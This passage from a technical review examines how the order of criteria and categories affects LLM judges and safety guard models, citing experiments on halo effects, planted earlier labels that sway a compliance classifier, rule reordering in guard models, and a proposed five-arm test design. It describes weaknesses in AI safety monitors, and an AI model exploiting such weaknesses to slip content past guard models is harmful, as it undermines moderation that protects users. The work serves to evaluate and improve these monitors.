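Averaging over three orders gave roughly two-thirds of the improvement in agreement with humans that ten gave, and averaging over five gave about 85%. Random orders worked as well as balanced ones. Xu and colleagues estimated this only for the order of score options, so the numbers may not hold for the order of criteria.

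Rotation beat the fixed order in 8 of 12 comparisons, and Xu and colleagues conclude that it helps mainly judges with a strong bias. This is plausible, because a pull towards the last option moves a borderline text more than a clear one, which can change the ranking of the texts, and a judge without such a pull has nothing to correct. But the gains match the strength of the bias only loosely. Gemma-3-27B had the strongest bias of all on the summaries and gained only 0.027, while the nearly neutral GPT-OSS-120B gained a significant 0.018.

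Another explanation for the gain from rotation is that averaging different answers removes accidental errors as well as bias. The ten calls in a fixed order were meant to rule this out, and they recovered just 8% of the gain. But random sampling was turned off, so they mostly repeated the same answer.

### One call or several?

If earlier scores strongly influence later ones, asking about each criterion in a separate call should make the scores less alike, and perhaps more accurate.

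In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested the first prediction on essay marking. Teachers' overall impression of an essay can affect their marks for grammar, argument and structure, which researchers call a halo effect. Sunkavalli had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays on five competencies. After removing the variation that essay quality, judge severity and competency difficulty could explain, Sunkavalli found an average correlation of 0.26 between the remaining parts of the five marks.

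In a follow-up on 125 essays, six of the cheaper models marked each competency in a separate call. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with a drop in five of the six models. This test was not in the study's original plan, and it did not change prompt order or output order. Separate calls removed both the earlier marks and the descriptions of the other competencies, so either could have caused the drop. About half of the halo remained when the models could not see their other marks, so earlier marks cannot explain that half.

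Human raters can also show a strong halo. When Sunkavalli compared models and human raters on the same essays and the same traits, the models did not show more halo than the humans. On one set of essays, the median model had a halo of 0.19 and the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On another, the median model had 0.37 and the humans had 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli's planned comparison had seemed to show more halo in the models than in trained human raters, but those raters had marked different essays on different criteria. Sunkavalli regards the question of whether models have a stronger halo as open, since the values depend heavily on how they are calculated. Even so, the like-for-like comparison is a reason not to read too much into the human figure of 0.315 in the GPT-4 experiment.

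Judging each criterion in a separate call did little for accuracy in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). The paper tested three models on about 1,000 texts from nine sets with human labels. The models judged one criterion per call in one format, and all the criteria in a single call, with a short explanation for each, in the other. Of the 27 comparisons between the formats, 16 showed practically equal accuracy (within 5 percentage points) and 7 were inconclusive. Two of the other 4 favoured the single call and two favoured separate calls. Only the two gains for the single call, both on essays by language learners, remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

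Two of the nine sets used only yes/no criteria, like a guard model's categories. One contains students' chemistry answers, with about seven criteria each, and the other contains chatbot replies to health questions, with about two. The table gives the change in accuracy when the model judged all the criteria at once, in percentage points, and the share of individual verdicts that differed between the formats:

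| Model | Accuracy change, chemistry | Verdicts that differed | Accuracy change, health | Verdicts that differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.9 | 11.8% | +0.5 | 11.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.7 | 6.6% | +0.5 | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +2.2 | 13.7% | +0.2 | 12.4% |

Accuracy hardly changed between the two formats, but up to one verdict in seven did. Some of these changes are random, because the models don't always give the same answer twice. Across all nine sets, switching format changed 3.5 to 10.3 percentage points more verdicts than repeating the same request. The extra changes must have corrected about as many verdicts as they made wrong. The two formats were run eight days apart, so an unannounced model update could also have caused some of the changes.

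Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found a similar null result with twelve judges in seven languages in *PRIMEAPE*. The judges compared pairs of chatbot replies on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Judging each criterion in a separate call lowered macro-F1 by only 0.2 points on average. When the judges also had to write a reason before each verdict, separate calls lowered it by 3.0 points, and all twelve judges did worse. The safety results are weak evidence about harm detection, because human annotators found the two replies equally safe in 94.6% of cases.

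Like Sunkavalli's follow-up, both experiments varied the number of criteria in each call, not their order. Their results are evidence against always asking about each criterion separately. Seeing the other criteria may help a model understand what each one covers, which could offset any harm from earlier answers.

### Planting an earlier judgement

The most direct way to test for influence is to write a false judgement into the context. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight models and 20 fairly good texts. The prompt described each text as a revision, gave an attempt number, and reported an earlier score, which was drawn at random between 0 and 3.99 out of 5. Prompt order and output order stayed the same.

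Seven of the eight models gave lower scores than they did without this information. The reductions ranged from 0.025 points for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.706 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear effect.

It is less clear that the number itself caused the shift. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36 with a planted score, but planted scores of 1.0 and 3.9 had almost the same effect. The hint that an earlier attempt had failed may have lowered the score instead. On a summarisation task, by contrast, each additional point in the planted score raised GPT-4.1's own score by about 0.27.

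Another test by Kapetanovic and colleagues is closer to harm categories. A company's compliance system sorts marketing messages into "compliant", "drifting" and "shaft", its name for prohibited content. GPT-4.1 classified 219 of these messages with and without a planted wrong label, which lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 messages it classified correctly on its own, 17 (10.2%) switched to the planted label. With a warning to disregard such information, only 7 of 163 switched. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't clearly help, as 20 of 149 switched.

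The planted label was an earlier answer to the same question about the same message. This is similar to giving a guard model another model's findings and asking for a second opinion. An operator who wants that opinion to be independent should leave the findings out. The result is weaker evidence about what happens inside a list, where an earlier S1 and a later S7 answer different questions, because an earlier answer is more relevant when it addresses the same question.

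This kind of influence can also occur in models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing token by token. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) asked such models which of two short texts was funnier and added a claim that 80% of earlier readers preferred one of them. When they moved the claim to the other text, Perplexity's Decider changed its choice on 40.4% of pairs, despite an instruction to judge only the texts.

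### From quality scores to harm categories

A graded score can move without changing a yes/no decision. Suppose a judge rated privacy harm from 1 to 5 and the operator acted on scores of 3 or more. An upward shift of 0.3 points, about the average gap that Xu and colleagues found between best and worst positions, would change the decision only for messages that otherwise score between 2.7 and 3. The original message about Sam Reed, with its full address, should score close to 5 in any order. The vaguer message, with a street but no house number, could fall on either side of the threshold. The share of harm decisions that depend on order could therefore be far smaller than "58 of 60 tests" suggests.

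Harm categories also tend to be more distinct than coherence and relevance, since a reader who finds a summary muddled may well find it less relevant too. But some taxonomies contain overlapping categories, such as Violence and Threat in AEGIS2.0, and an overall impression is most likely to spread between those.

Two features of guard models could make the pull stronger than it was in these judges. Llama Guard writes "unsafe" before any category, so a general judgement of danger is already in the context when it picks the first category code. Guard models are also trained on correct lists, which teaches them to rely on earlier labels, whereas the judges in these experiments were mostly general-purpose models.

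The effect may also run in a different direction in guard models than in judges. A halo makes scores more alike, so it would lead a guard model to report extra harms once it had found one. But models that write lists tend to concentrate on one label at each step and often stop too early, and therefore report too few labels. A judge must score every criterion and cannot stop early, so experiments on judges cannot show which tendency would be stronger in a guard model.

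None of these experiments changed the order of yes/no criteria while keeping everything else fixed. The nearest substitute is the chemistry and health results of Rao and Callison-Burch, which suggest that a guard model's average accuracy could stay the same in two orders while the categories it reports for individual messages change. An experimenter therefore needs to compare the answers message by message.

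## How far can the categories reported by a guard model be relied on?

Changing the order of the rules in a policy changes some guard models' verdicts, but nobody appears to have published a test of whether reordering a taxonomy also changes the complete list of categories a model reports. Caution is also warranted because some guard models are trained on few or no examples with several harms, and even the better ones often get the complete list wrong.

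### Guard models with the rules reordered

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, gave four models the same texts with the rules in original, reversed and shuffled order. Two were guard models, DynaGuard-8B and GuardReasoner-3B. The other two were versions of Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, and one of these versions reasons in writing before it answers. The texts came from GuardSet-X, a benchmark in which a single rule decides whether each text is safe.

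| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, reordered | Texts with a consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.65% | 74.23% | 86.73% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.70% | 67.07% | 65.66% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.60% | 72.83% | 79.64% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.25% | 77.68% | 89.13% |

DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell by 7.4 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance in a test sample of 2,000 texts. GuardReasoner-3B's accuracy rose by 6.4 points, although its verdict was inconsistent on a third of the texts. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B had almost the same accuracy in both conditions, yet about one verdict in nine depended on the order, which an operator who checked only average accuracy would have missed.

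The large standard deviations that Li and colleagues report for consistency, and treat as further evidence of arbitrary changes, add no information to the consistency rates. Each text counts as either consistent or inconsistent, and the standard deviation of a yes/no variable follows directly from its average. For Qwen3-4B, the reported 40.27 points is √(0.7964 × 0.2036) = 0.4027.

Some of DynaGuard's inconsistency may be random, because the smaller DynaGuard-4B samples randomly even when the experimenter turns sampling off. Randomness is unlikely to explain why category order affected a fifth of Qwen3-4B's verdicts, however. In a separate check on 100 GuardSet-X texts, that model's accuracy did not vary over 15 runs with random sampling switched on.

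This test changed only the prompt order. Each text had one deciding rule, so a correct list could never contain more than one. The scores did not depend on which rule the model named.

A second test, in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* by Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), did check the named rule. It used LPG-4B, the guard model that Li and colleagues built and trained with a newly drawn and shuffled list of rules for every example, to discourage it from relying on position. Sadhu and colleagues gave it 200 cases that broke a rule, and listed that rule among four irrelevant ones. Reordering the list left the verdict unchanged in 92.5% of cases. LPG-4B identifies a rule by its number in the list, and it gave the correct number 91% to 95% of the time, including when the list was shuffled. The number therefore followed the text of the rule, as an operator would want from a category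 code. However, the four irrelevant rules came from other fields, so the right one was easy to find. Choosing between similar categories, such as Violence and Threat, would be harder.

A guard model can also name the right rule without applying it correctly. In one case that Sadhu and colleagues wrote, a bank may use simplified checks for dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. Using them for a retail account that holds $2,500 breaks this rule, but would be allowed if the two limits were swapped. When Sadhu and colleagues replaced broken rules with permissive versions like this, LPG-4B changed its verdict in only 7.1% of the cases it had flagged. Reordering the list of rules, which should change no verdicts, changed about as many. So the rule number LPG-4B reports is good evidence of which rule is relevant, but weak evidence that the text breaks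 it.

Removing the rule that the content breaks should change the verdict to "safe". The verdict changed in 44.5% of the cases LPG-4B had flagged. In a similar test by Li and colleagues, it changed in 36% of cases for DynaGuard-8B and 64% for Qwen3-4B. If a model still answers "unsafe" and its format requires a category, it has to name one that doesn't apply. An operator who deletes Privacy from a taxonomy may therefore see home addresses reported under another category.

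The order of options can affect a model's answer even when the model writes no text. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that read a question and a list of options, then return a probability for each option in a single pass. Their worst-case score counts a question only if the model chooses the right option in every order tested. On hard knowledge questions, this score was 13.5% to 64.2% lower than the model's average accuracy. For OpenAI's Decisions API, the drop on a task of recognising users' requests grew from 2.2% with 4 options to 55.8% with 151. Part of that growth comes from the measure, because the number of orders tested equalled the number of options, so longer lists gave the model more chances to fail. These models choose only one option, so the results don't show whether order causes guard models to miss second categories,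 but they are a reason to be careful about prompt order in long taxonomies.

### One category per text in Llama Guard's data

The original Llama Guard dates from 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest, but its successors kept its output format. Inan and colleagues give the number of texts in each category of their dataset, a quarter of which they set aside for testing:

| Category | Prompts | Responses |
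|---|---|---|
| Safe | 7,228 | 6,550 |
| Criminal Planning | 3,915 | 4,292 |
| Violence & Hate | 1,750 | 1,909 |
| Regulated or Controlled Substances | 566 | 581 |
| Sexual Content | 283 | 347 |
| Guns & Illegal Weapons | 166 | 222 |
| Suicide & Self-Harm | 89 | 96 |

Each column adds up to exactly 13,997, the size of the dataset, so each text apparently has only one category. The output format allows a longer list, but these examples would have taught the model to stop after one code. A request for help buying an illegal gun to shoot a neighbour belongs under both weapons and violence, but its training answer would have named only one.

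For many of these texts, a single category was correct by definition. About 58% of the unsafe prompts were in Criminal Planning, which applies only when no other category does.

Shuffling the category codes in training was a sensible precaution, but Inan and colleagues report no comparison with a model trained without shuffling and no test of whether renumbering the categories changes the answers. Shuffling also cannot teach the model how to continue a list if every training answer has at most one code.

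The paper's scores for individual categories can give a false impression of how reliable the list is. On prompts, the areas under the precision-recall curve range from 0.692 for Sexual Content to 0.944 for Regulated or Controlled Substances, where 1 is perfect. Inan and colleagues calculated them by putting only one category in the instructions at a time and using the model's score for its safe-or-unsafe answer. The results therefore measure how well Llama Guard recognises a harm when that is the only category it is given, not whether it would add that harm to a list that already contained another.

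### Do newer guard models learn longer lists?

Some newer guard models are trained on texts with several violations, but such texts can be rare. In LPG-4B's training data, only 7.5% of the unsafe examples break more than one rule. Li and colleagues report an average of 0.63 violations per example, which implies that these multi-violation texts break about three rules each on average, so the training data includes some longer lists. *AEGIS2.0* let annotators choose three or four categories but told them to use as few as possible.

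The guard model in *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) assigns each item one of 15 harm categories, or none, so it produces no list in which order dependence could arise. But it would always leave out either the threat or the address in the message about Sam Reed.

Published scores often cover only the verdict, as Qwen3Guard's do. *GSPR* also evaluates the categories and reports that Llama Guard 3-8B and GuardReasoner-8B failed to identify the correct ones. The Llama Guard result applies to the prompt format used in that test, so the model may perform differently with Meta's own taxonomy.

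*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative results. The AdaGuard model checks the actions of AI agents against a policy of 1 to 100 rules, and writes a short explanation followed by the identifiers of all the broken rules. Feng and colleagues included training examples with reordered rules and changed identifiers. They also required the answer to follow the order of the policy. In training, a correct set in the wrong order earned a slightly smaller reward, and in testing it counted as invalid. Reordering the policy therefore changes the correct output order too. Feng and colleagues don't report how often reordering changes the model's answer.

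The 8-billion-parameter AdaGuard reported exactly the right set of broken rules in 77.1% of 1,000 test cases. Half of the 1,000 cases broke no rule, so the right set was empty. The published precision and recall imply that the model handled 484 of these 500 cases correctly. That leaves 287 fully correct lists for the 500 cases with a violation, or 57%. AdaGuard detected a violation in 411 of those 500 cases, so its list was wrong or incomplete in 30% of the cases it correctly flagged.

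Most of the guard model's errors with individual rules were omissions. It reported 65.6% of the broken rules, and 85.0% of the rules it reported were correct, so a missing rule is weaker evidence than a reported one. The reverse can be true of other models. On the same cases, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.2 found 78.2% of the broken rules, but only 44.2% of the rules it reported were correct.

### Checking several policies at once

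OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models read a policy supplied by the operator and reason in writing before they classify a text. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), each model received several policies at once, and the measure was exact match:

| Model | Exact match |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
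| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal to OpenAI) | 52.2% |

Exact match treats one wrong decision in ten as a complete failure, so these scores can look alarming even if the model judges most individual policies correctly. If a model checked ten policies and was right about each one 92.6% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all ten right 46.3% of the time. The same score would require 85.7% accuracy on each policy with five policies, and 96.2% with twenty. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used, so the accuracy on a single policy could be inside or outside this range.

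The results also don't show that the order of the policies caused the low scores, because OpenAI reports no results for different orders or for the same policies checked one at a time. A model could fail this test because a policy is ambiguous, because the model misreads the text, or because one decision affects another, and the score would look the same in each case. Training clearly mattered, since gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 13.8 points above gpt-oss-120b, the model OpenAI made it from.

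Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, provide the missing comparison on a different benchmark. Its simplest level has about 16 independent rules per conversation, of which the conversation breaks 5.5 on average. The models either listed all the broken rules in one answer or judged each rule in a separate call. The table gives the share of conversations with exactly the right set:

| Model | One list | Separate calls |
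|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 36.8% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 47.8% |

With a separate call for each rule, no earlier decision can influence a later one. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b still got more than half of the sets wrong this way, so order cannot be the main cause of those failures. The model scored 7.9 points higher with separate calls than with the single list. Order effects may explain some of that gain, but separate calls also shorten the prompt and remove the other rules from it. GPT-5.5 did worse with separate calls.

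Exact match again makes the lists look worse than they are, because it counts a list with any error as wrong. Zhang and colleagues also calculated what share of the rules in either the model's list or the correct one appeared in only one of the two. For gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's single lists, that share was 18.0%, although 61.4% of the lists contained at least one error.

The lists were far less reliable when rules depended on one another. At the next level of the benchmark, some rules make exceptions to others or add conditions to them. There, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b found the exact set in 2.0% of conversations. With separate calls it found the exact set in 42.3%, but Zhang and colleagues had already gathered the relevant rules for each call, which removed much of the difficulty. A taxonomy with a leftover category such as Criminal Planning contains a simple dependence of this kind.

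### Which uses are exposed?

How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the operator does with the answer. Suppose that a guard model writes only "S1" for the message about Sam Reed and leaves out S7, the code for Privacy:

| Use | What can affect it | Result of the missing S7 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking on the verdict | Prompt order | None, because the message is still blocked |
| Routing by category | Prompt order and output order | The privacy team never sees the address |
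| Escalating severe harms | Prompt order and output order | None here, but serious if the missing category is one that requires urgent action |
| Category statistics | Prompt order and output order | The privacy count is one too low |
| Comparing taxonomy versions | Prompt order, output order and codes | A change in the format can look like a change in users' behaviour |

Blocking is the safest use if the model writes its verdict before the list of categories, as Llama Guard does, because a wrong category then can't affect the verdict. Prompt order can still change the verdict, as DynaGuard-8B's results show. A wrong category could also affect anything written after the list, such as Qwen3Guard's label for whether a reply was a refusal.

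Routing is more vulnerable to category errors because the verdict cannot make up for them. The message about Sam Reed goes to the team that handles violence, whose members may not know what to do about a published address. A wrong extra category takes up a few minutes of the privacy team's time, while a missing one may leave the address online. An operator with this problem could send the privacy team a sample of unsafe messages without the code S7 and see how many contain personal information.

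Average scores barely change when a guard model misses rare, severe harms. Suppose 10,000 unsafe messages include 20 about suicide, and a guard model with 14 categories leaves the suicide code off 10 of them because it stops after an earlier category. Those 10 errors are only 0.007% of its 140,000 yes/no decisions, but they affect half of the messages that most need a person's attention. Developers also have few examples for training models on such categories. Llama Guard's dataset had just 89 prompts about suicide and self-harm.

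Errors that all go in the same direction distort statistics. Suppose 1,000 messages a month contain both a threat and an address, and in 300 of them the guard model omits whichever category comes second in its taxonomy. With Violent Crimes first, the operator counts 1,000 threats and 700 privacy violations. If a new version of the taxonomy puts Privacy first, the same messages produce 700 threats and 1,000 privacy violations. The monthly chart would show a 30% fall in threats and a 43% rise in privacy violations, although users had not changed their behaviour. More data would not correct this error. The operator would have to run both versions on the same messages to find out how much of the change comes from the new taxonomy.

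## How would one test a guard model for order dependence?

The test proposed here takes each of its parts from a published experiment, but the combination, applied to a guard model's complete list of categories, appears to be new. In the closest existing test, Li and colleagues reordered the rules in a policy, but only one rule decided each verdict. They also did not report how often individual verdicts changed when the prompt stayed the same.

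### Texts with two confirmed harms

The main test set needs texts in which people have confirmed at least two harm categories. It also needs two control groups. Texts with one harm show whether changing the order adds a false category, and safe texts show whether it causes a false alarm.

Few public datasets have suitable labels. Of the seven safety datasets Ghosh and colleagues compared, only three had human-labelled harm categories: their own AEGIS2.0, an OpenAI moderation set and BeaverTails. BeaverTails is the largest, with safety labels for 333,963 question-answer pairs (Ji, Liu and colleagues, *BeaverTails*, 2023). Those labels describe the question and answer together, so the guard model would need both as input.

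In AEGIS2.0, the 16,880 standalone prompts are a better choice than the 17,368 prompt-response pairs. At least three people annotated each item, with about 74% agreement. For the pairs, however, they labelled the conversation as a whole, and three language models then supplied the categories for unsafe responses. Ghosh and colleagues kept every category that any model named, so a label of "Violence, Threat" could mean that two models gave different names to one harm. The models' lists may also have order effects of their own.

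The single-category labels need checking too. Since the annotators had to choose as few categories as possible, a text with one label may contain a second harm. An experimenter could ask two or more new annotators a separate yes/no question about each category and treat a category as confirmed only if they agree.

*MetaHarm* (2025) is a poor match for a chatbot's guard model because it covers YouTube videos, and its six categories include clickbait and addictive content. It does have labels from domain experts, crowdworkers and GPT-4-Turbo, so one could use it to compare kinds of annotator.

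Texts that annotators disagree on are still useful, because one can measure whether the answer changes without knowing which answer is correct. Most changes may occur on these texts. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, tested Jev, a commercial decision model, on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. When Jev gave its top answer a probability below 0.5, it chose the first option 42.5% of the time, although that option was correct only 21.8% of the time. When the probability was at least 0.9, Jev showed no preference for the first option. A test set containing only clear cases, like the original message about Sam Reed, could therefore make a guard model look more stable than it is.

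### Five arms

The experimenter runs every text through five arms:

| Arm | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Identical repeats | Nothing | The whole prompt |
| Prompt order | The order of the category descriptions | The code attached to each description |
| Codes | The code attached to each description | The order of the descriptions |
| Output order | The order in which the model decides on the categories | The taxonomy in the prompt |
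| Supplied category | The first code in the answer, which the experimenter writes | The whole prompt |

**Identical repeats** measure how often the answer changes even though the prompt stays the same. Turning off random sampling doesn't guarantee identical answers, especially from a model on a provider's servers. When Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares sent Jev each cybersecurity question in four option orders, the answer changed on 37.4% of questions. It also changed on 9.2% when they sent the same prompt four times, so about a quarter of the apparent order effect was noise.

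A large share of the answer changes in such a test can be unrelated to order. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) gave Gemini models sets of medical images in six different orders and, separately, six times in the same order. Gemini 3 Flash changed its answer on 14% of questions when the order varied and on 10% when it didn't. Without the same-order runs, all 14% would have looked like order dependence.

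Testing every possible **prompt order** is impractical, so the test needs a sample. Liu and colleagues use a random Latin square, a set of orders in which each option appears in each position exactly once. For 14 categories, that means 14 orders. This balances positions just as well as the rotations that Xu and colleagues used for judges, but unlike them, it doesn't keep the same categories next to each other.

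The experimenter should first check whether any category description refers to its position. Moving a description such as "any harm not listed above" changes the policy, so a guard model that then changes its answer may be right. Paruchuri and colleagues had a similar problem with a set of 70 image questions, and excluded 52 of them because the wording referred to an image's position.

An option's code can affect a model's choice separately from the option's position. Jev chose the first option, A, too often, so Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares replaced the letters with symbols that have no natural order. The preference for the first position remained, so it didn't depend on the letter. When they instead shuffled the letters among the positions, the first position received 30.5% of choices and the letter A received 31.2%, which suggests that the letter had some influence of its own.

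The experimenter has to translate the guard model's codes back into category names before comparing answers. Recording the order of the model's list is also useful. A model that sorts by number will change its output order when the codes change, while one that follows the order of the prompt will change it when the descriptions move.

**Output order** is harder to control because Llama Guard's format has no setting for it. One method is to add an instruction such as "list the categories from S14 to S1" and check that the model follows it. The comparison prompt then needs the matching instruction, "from S1 to S14", so that both prompts have almost the same wording. Another method is to have software write each category code, such as "S7:", and let the model fill in "yes" or "no" before moving on to the next code. The prompt can stay the same, but a model trained to write lists may do badly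 in this format.

**A supplied category** tests directly whether one code affects the next. For the message about Sam Reed, the experimenter writes "unsafe" and "S1" at the start of the answer and reads the probability that the model continues with S7. The experimenter then replaces S1 with S3, the code for sex-related crimes, which don't occur in the message. Invented probabilities show what this could reveal:

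| Supplied code | Probability of a comma | Probability of "7" after the comma | Probability that S7 comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| S3 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

Here the wrong code mainly makes the model more likely to stop, rather than to choose a different second category. Both supplied codes have lower numbers than S7, so a habit of sorting the list cannot explain the difference. But after S3 the model might write S1 next and S7 third, so the experimenter should also let it finish the list and check whether S7 appears anywhere.

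### How far can wording alone move results?

The prompts being compared must differ only in the order of the categories, since small changes in wording can have large effects. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge whether six models had given harmful responses to 400 requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. Zhang wrote 12 versions of the judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Depending on the version, the judge called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful.

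Some versions asked for a claim-by-claim analysis and others for an overall judgement, and some told the judge that it was a safety expert. Even among versions with the same approach that differed only in phrasing, DeepSeek V3's rate varied by up to 20.1 percentage points. Averaged over the six models, the largest difference from rephrasing alone was 10.8 points, compared with 13.4 points across all 12 versions.

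The effect was concentrated in copyright requests, where the harmful share moved by 39.6 points. No other category moved by more than 5.4. Since copyright requests make up a quarter of the benchmark, they probably account for most of the overall swings. The harmful share for harassment didn't move at all, but it averaged 0.0%, so this isn't evidence that judgements of harassment are robust. Zhang had no human labels to show which version was most accurate, and did not repeat identical prompts to measure noise.

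A sixth arm could reword the category descriptions but keep their order. If rewording changes 15% of the category sets and reordering changes 10%, wording is a larger problem than order, and an operator who worries only about order will miss it.

### Measuring the changes

Four measures cover the main ways in which an answer can change:

- The *set-change rate* is the share of texts for which the set of reported categories differs from the set in a baseline run.
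- *Jaccard overlap* shows how large the change is. If the answer goes from "S1,S7" to "S1", the overlap is one half. Two empty sets count as a perfect match.
- *Recall by position* is the share of confirmed cases of a category that the model reports, calculated separately for each position in the order.
- The *verdict-change rate* is the share of texts that switch between "safe" and "unsafe".

An experimenter should also calculate the set-change rate using only texts whose verdict stayed the same. Otherwise, every switch from "unsafe" to "safe" counts as a lost category. In the form version of the output-order arm, the verdict comes first and the prompt doesn't change, so the verdict should vary no more than it does between repeats. If it varies more, the software probably has a fault.

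The comparison should use exact categories, not broad groups. Ghosh and colleagues report category accuracy of up to 94%, but they count a prediction as correct if it belongs to the same broad theme as the human label. This scoring could hide a change from one category to a related one.

Average accuracy is also a poor substitute for these measures. Jev's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions varied by only 0.8 percentage points across the four orders, even though more than a third of its answers changed.

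Testing more orders raises the chance of seeing at least one change, so the experimenter should run as many repeats as orders. Another option is the pairwise flip rate, which Liu and colleagues define as the share of pairs of orders that give different answers. Suppose 13 of 14 orders produce "S1,S7" and one produces "S1". If any change counts, this text scores as 100% unstable, but only 13 of the 91 pairs differ, so the flip rate is 14%.

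### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter runs 500 texts through a guard model three times, twice with the same prompt and once with the categories in the prompt reordered. Compared with the first run, the set of categories the model lists changes for 10 texts in the repeat run and 50 in the reordered run. The set-change rates are 2% and 10%, so reordering adds 8 percentage points.

Both rates come from the same texts, which calls for a paired test. McNemar's test also needs to know how many texts changed in both runs. If the number is 6, the results are:

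| | Changed when reordered | Unchanged when reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Changed when repeated | 6 | 4 |
| Unchanged when repeated | 44 | 446 |

The test excludes the 452 texts that behaved the same way in both runs. If order had no effect, each of the other 48 would be equally likely to change only in the repeat or only in the reordered run. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 44 to 4 would then be about 1.5 in a billion. Even if no text had changed in both runs, the split would have been 50 to 10, and the probability of one at least that uneven would be about 1.6 in ten million.

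With 6 shared changes, the 95% confidence interval for the 8-point difference runs from about 5.4 to 10.6 points. The difference estimates how much instability the category order adds, but it doesn't identify which of the 50 changes it caused.

This example uses only one new order. With a full Latin square, the experimenter could calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling the texts, keeping all the runs of each text together. The experimenter could then test whether a category's recall depends on its position with Cochran's Q test, the equivalent for yes/no results of the Friedman test that Xu and colleagues used for scores.

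### Do the probabilities agree?

If a guard model gives a yes/no answer for each category, the experimenter can also check whether its probabilities are consistent between orders. For two categories A and B, the chain rule requires:

P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B)

The experimenter first asks about A and reads the probability of "yes". The software then enters "yes" as the answer, whatever the model would have chosen, and asks about B. A second run starts with B. The first row below uses the probabilities for the vague message about Sam Reed, where A is Violent Crimes and B is Privacy:

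| Result | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.56 × 0.446 = 0.25 | 0.54 × 0.463 = 0.25 |
| Fail | 0.56 × 0.446 = 0.25 | 0.54 × 0.70 = 0.38 |

A guard model fails the test if its probability that both categories apply depends on which question comes first. The same check should cover the answer combinations that contain a "no".

Even if the probabilities agree and the model passes the check, it can still report a different set of categories, in which case greedy decoding is the cause. A failed check means that the probabilities themselves depend on the order.

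Rounding alone can produce a small gap. Jev's probabilities, for example, are rounded to two decimal places. With rounded conditional probabilities, the passing case gives 0.56 × 0.45 = 0.252 and 0.54 × 0.46 ≈ 0.248, so it appears to fail. To count as evidence of order dependence, a gap should be larger than both the rounding error and the differences between identical repeats. The check doesn't work on Llama Guard's ordinary lists, which don't give marginal probabilities.

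### Learned correlation or artefact?

If supplying S1 makes S7 more likely, the model may have learned that the two harms often occur together. Human labels can show how strong that link should be. Suppose annotators find violence in 200 of 1,000 messages, privacy violations in 100, and both in 40. Privacy violations then occur in 20% of the violent messages, twice their overall rate of 10%. Violence occurs in 40% of the messages that violate privacy, twice its overall rate of 20%.

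If each category roughly doubles the other's probability, the guard model could have learned this from realistic data. If one category instead multiplies the other's probability by five, or raises it in one order and lowers it in the other, the human labels don't support the effect.

Even a doubling may be unjustified once the model has processed the text, so the clearest test for an artefact uses messages on which every annotator agrees about Privacy. For these messages, the supplied code should make almost no difference.

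For vaguer messages, the experimenter can compare annotators who read the same text. If those who saw violence in it were also more likely to see a privacy violation, some dependence between the two decisions is reasonable. Three annotators are too few to measure this for one message, so the experimenter would have to combine data from many similar messages. The annotators should also be free to choose every category that applies, unlike the AEGIS2.0 annotators.

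## Can order-free category scores be recovered from a guard model that writes lists?

Order-free category scores can be partly recovered. A guard model also assigns probabilities to the lists it didn't write, and these contain information about the categories it left out. *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (Praharaj and Kasundra, 2025) uses those probabilities to score each category without retraining the model. Its best score sums over all the output orders, so it doesn't depend on which category the model writes first, but it can still depend on the order of the categories in the prompt.

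### Three scores from one set of outputs

Suppose a guard model checks the message about Sam Reed and gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.90. The first category is then S1 (Violent Crimes) with probability 0.60, S7 (Privacy) with 0.35 or S2 (Non-Violent Crimes) with 0.05. After S1, the model stops with probability 0.55 and otherwise adds S7. After S7, it stops with probability 0.60 and otherwise adds S1. After S2, it always stops. These invented probabilities allow six outputs:

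| Output | Calculation | Probability |
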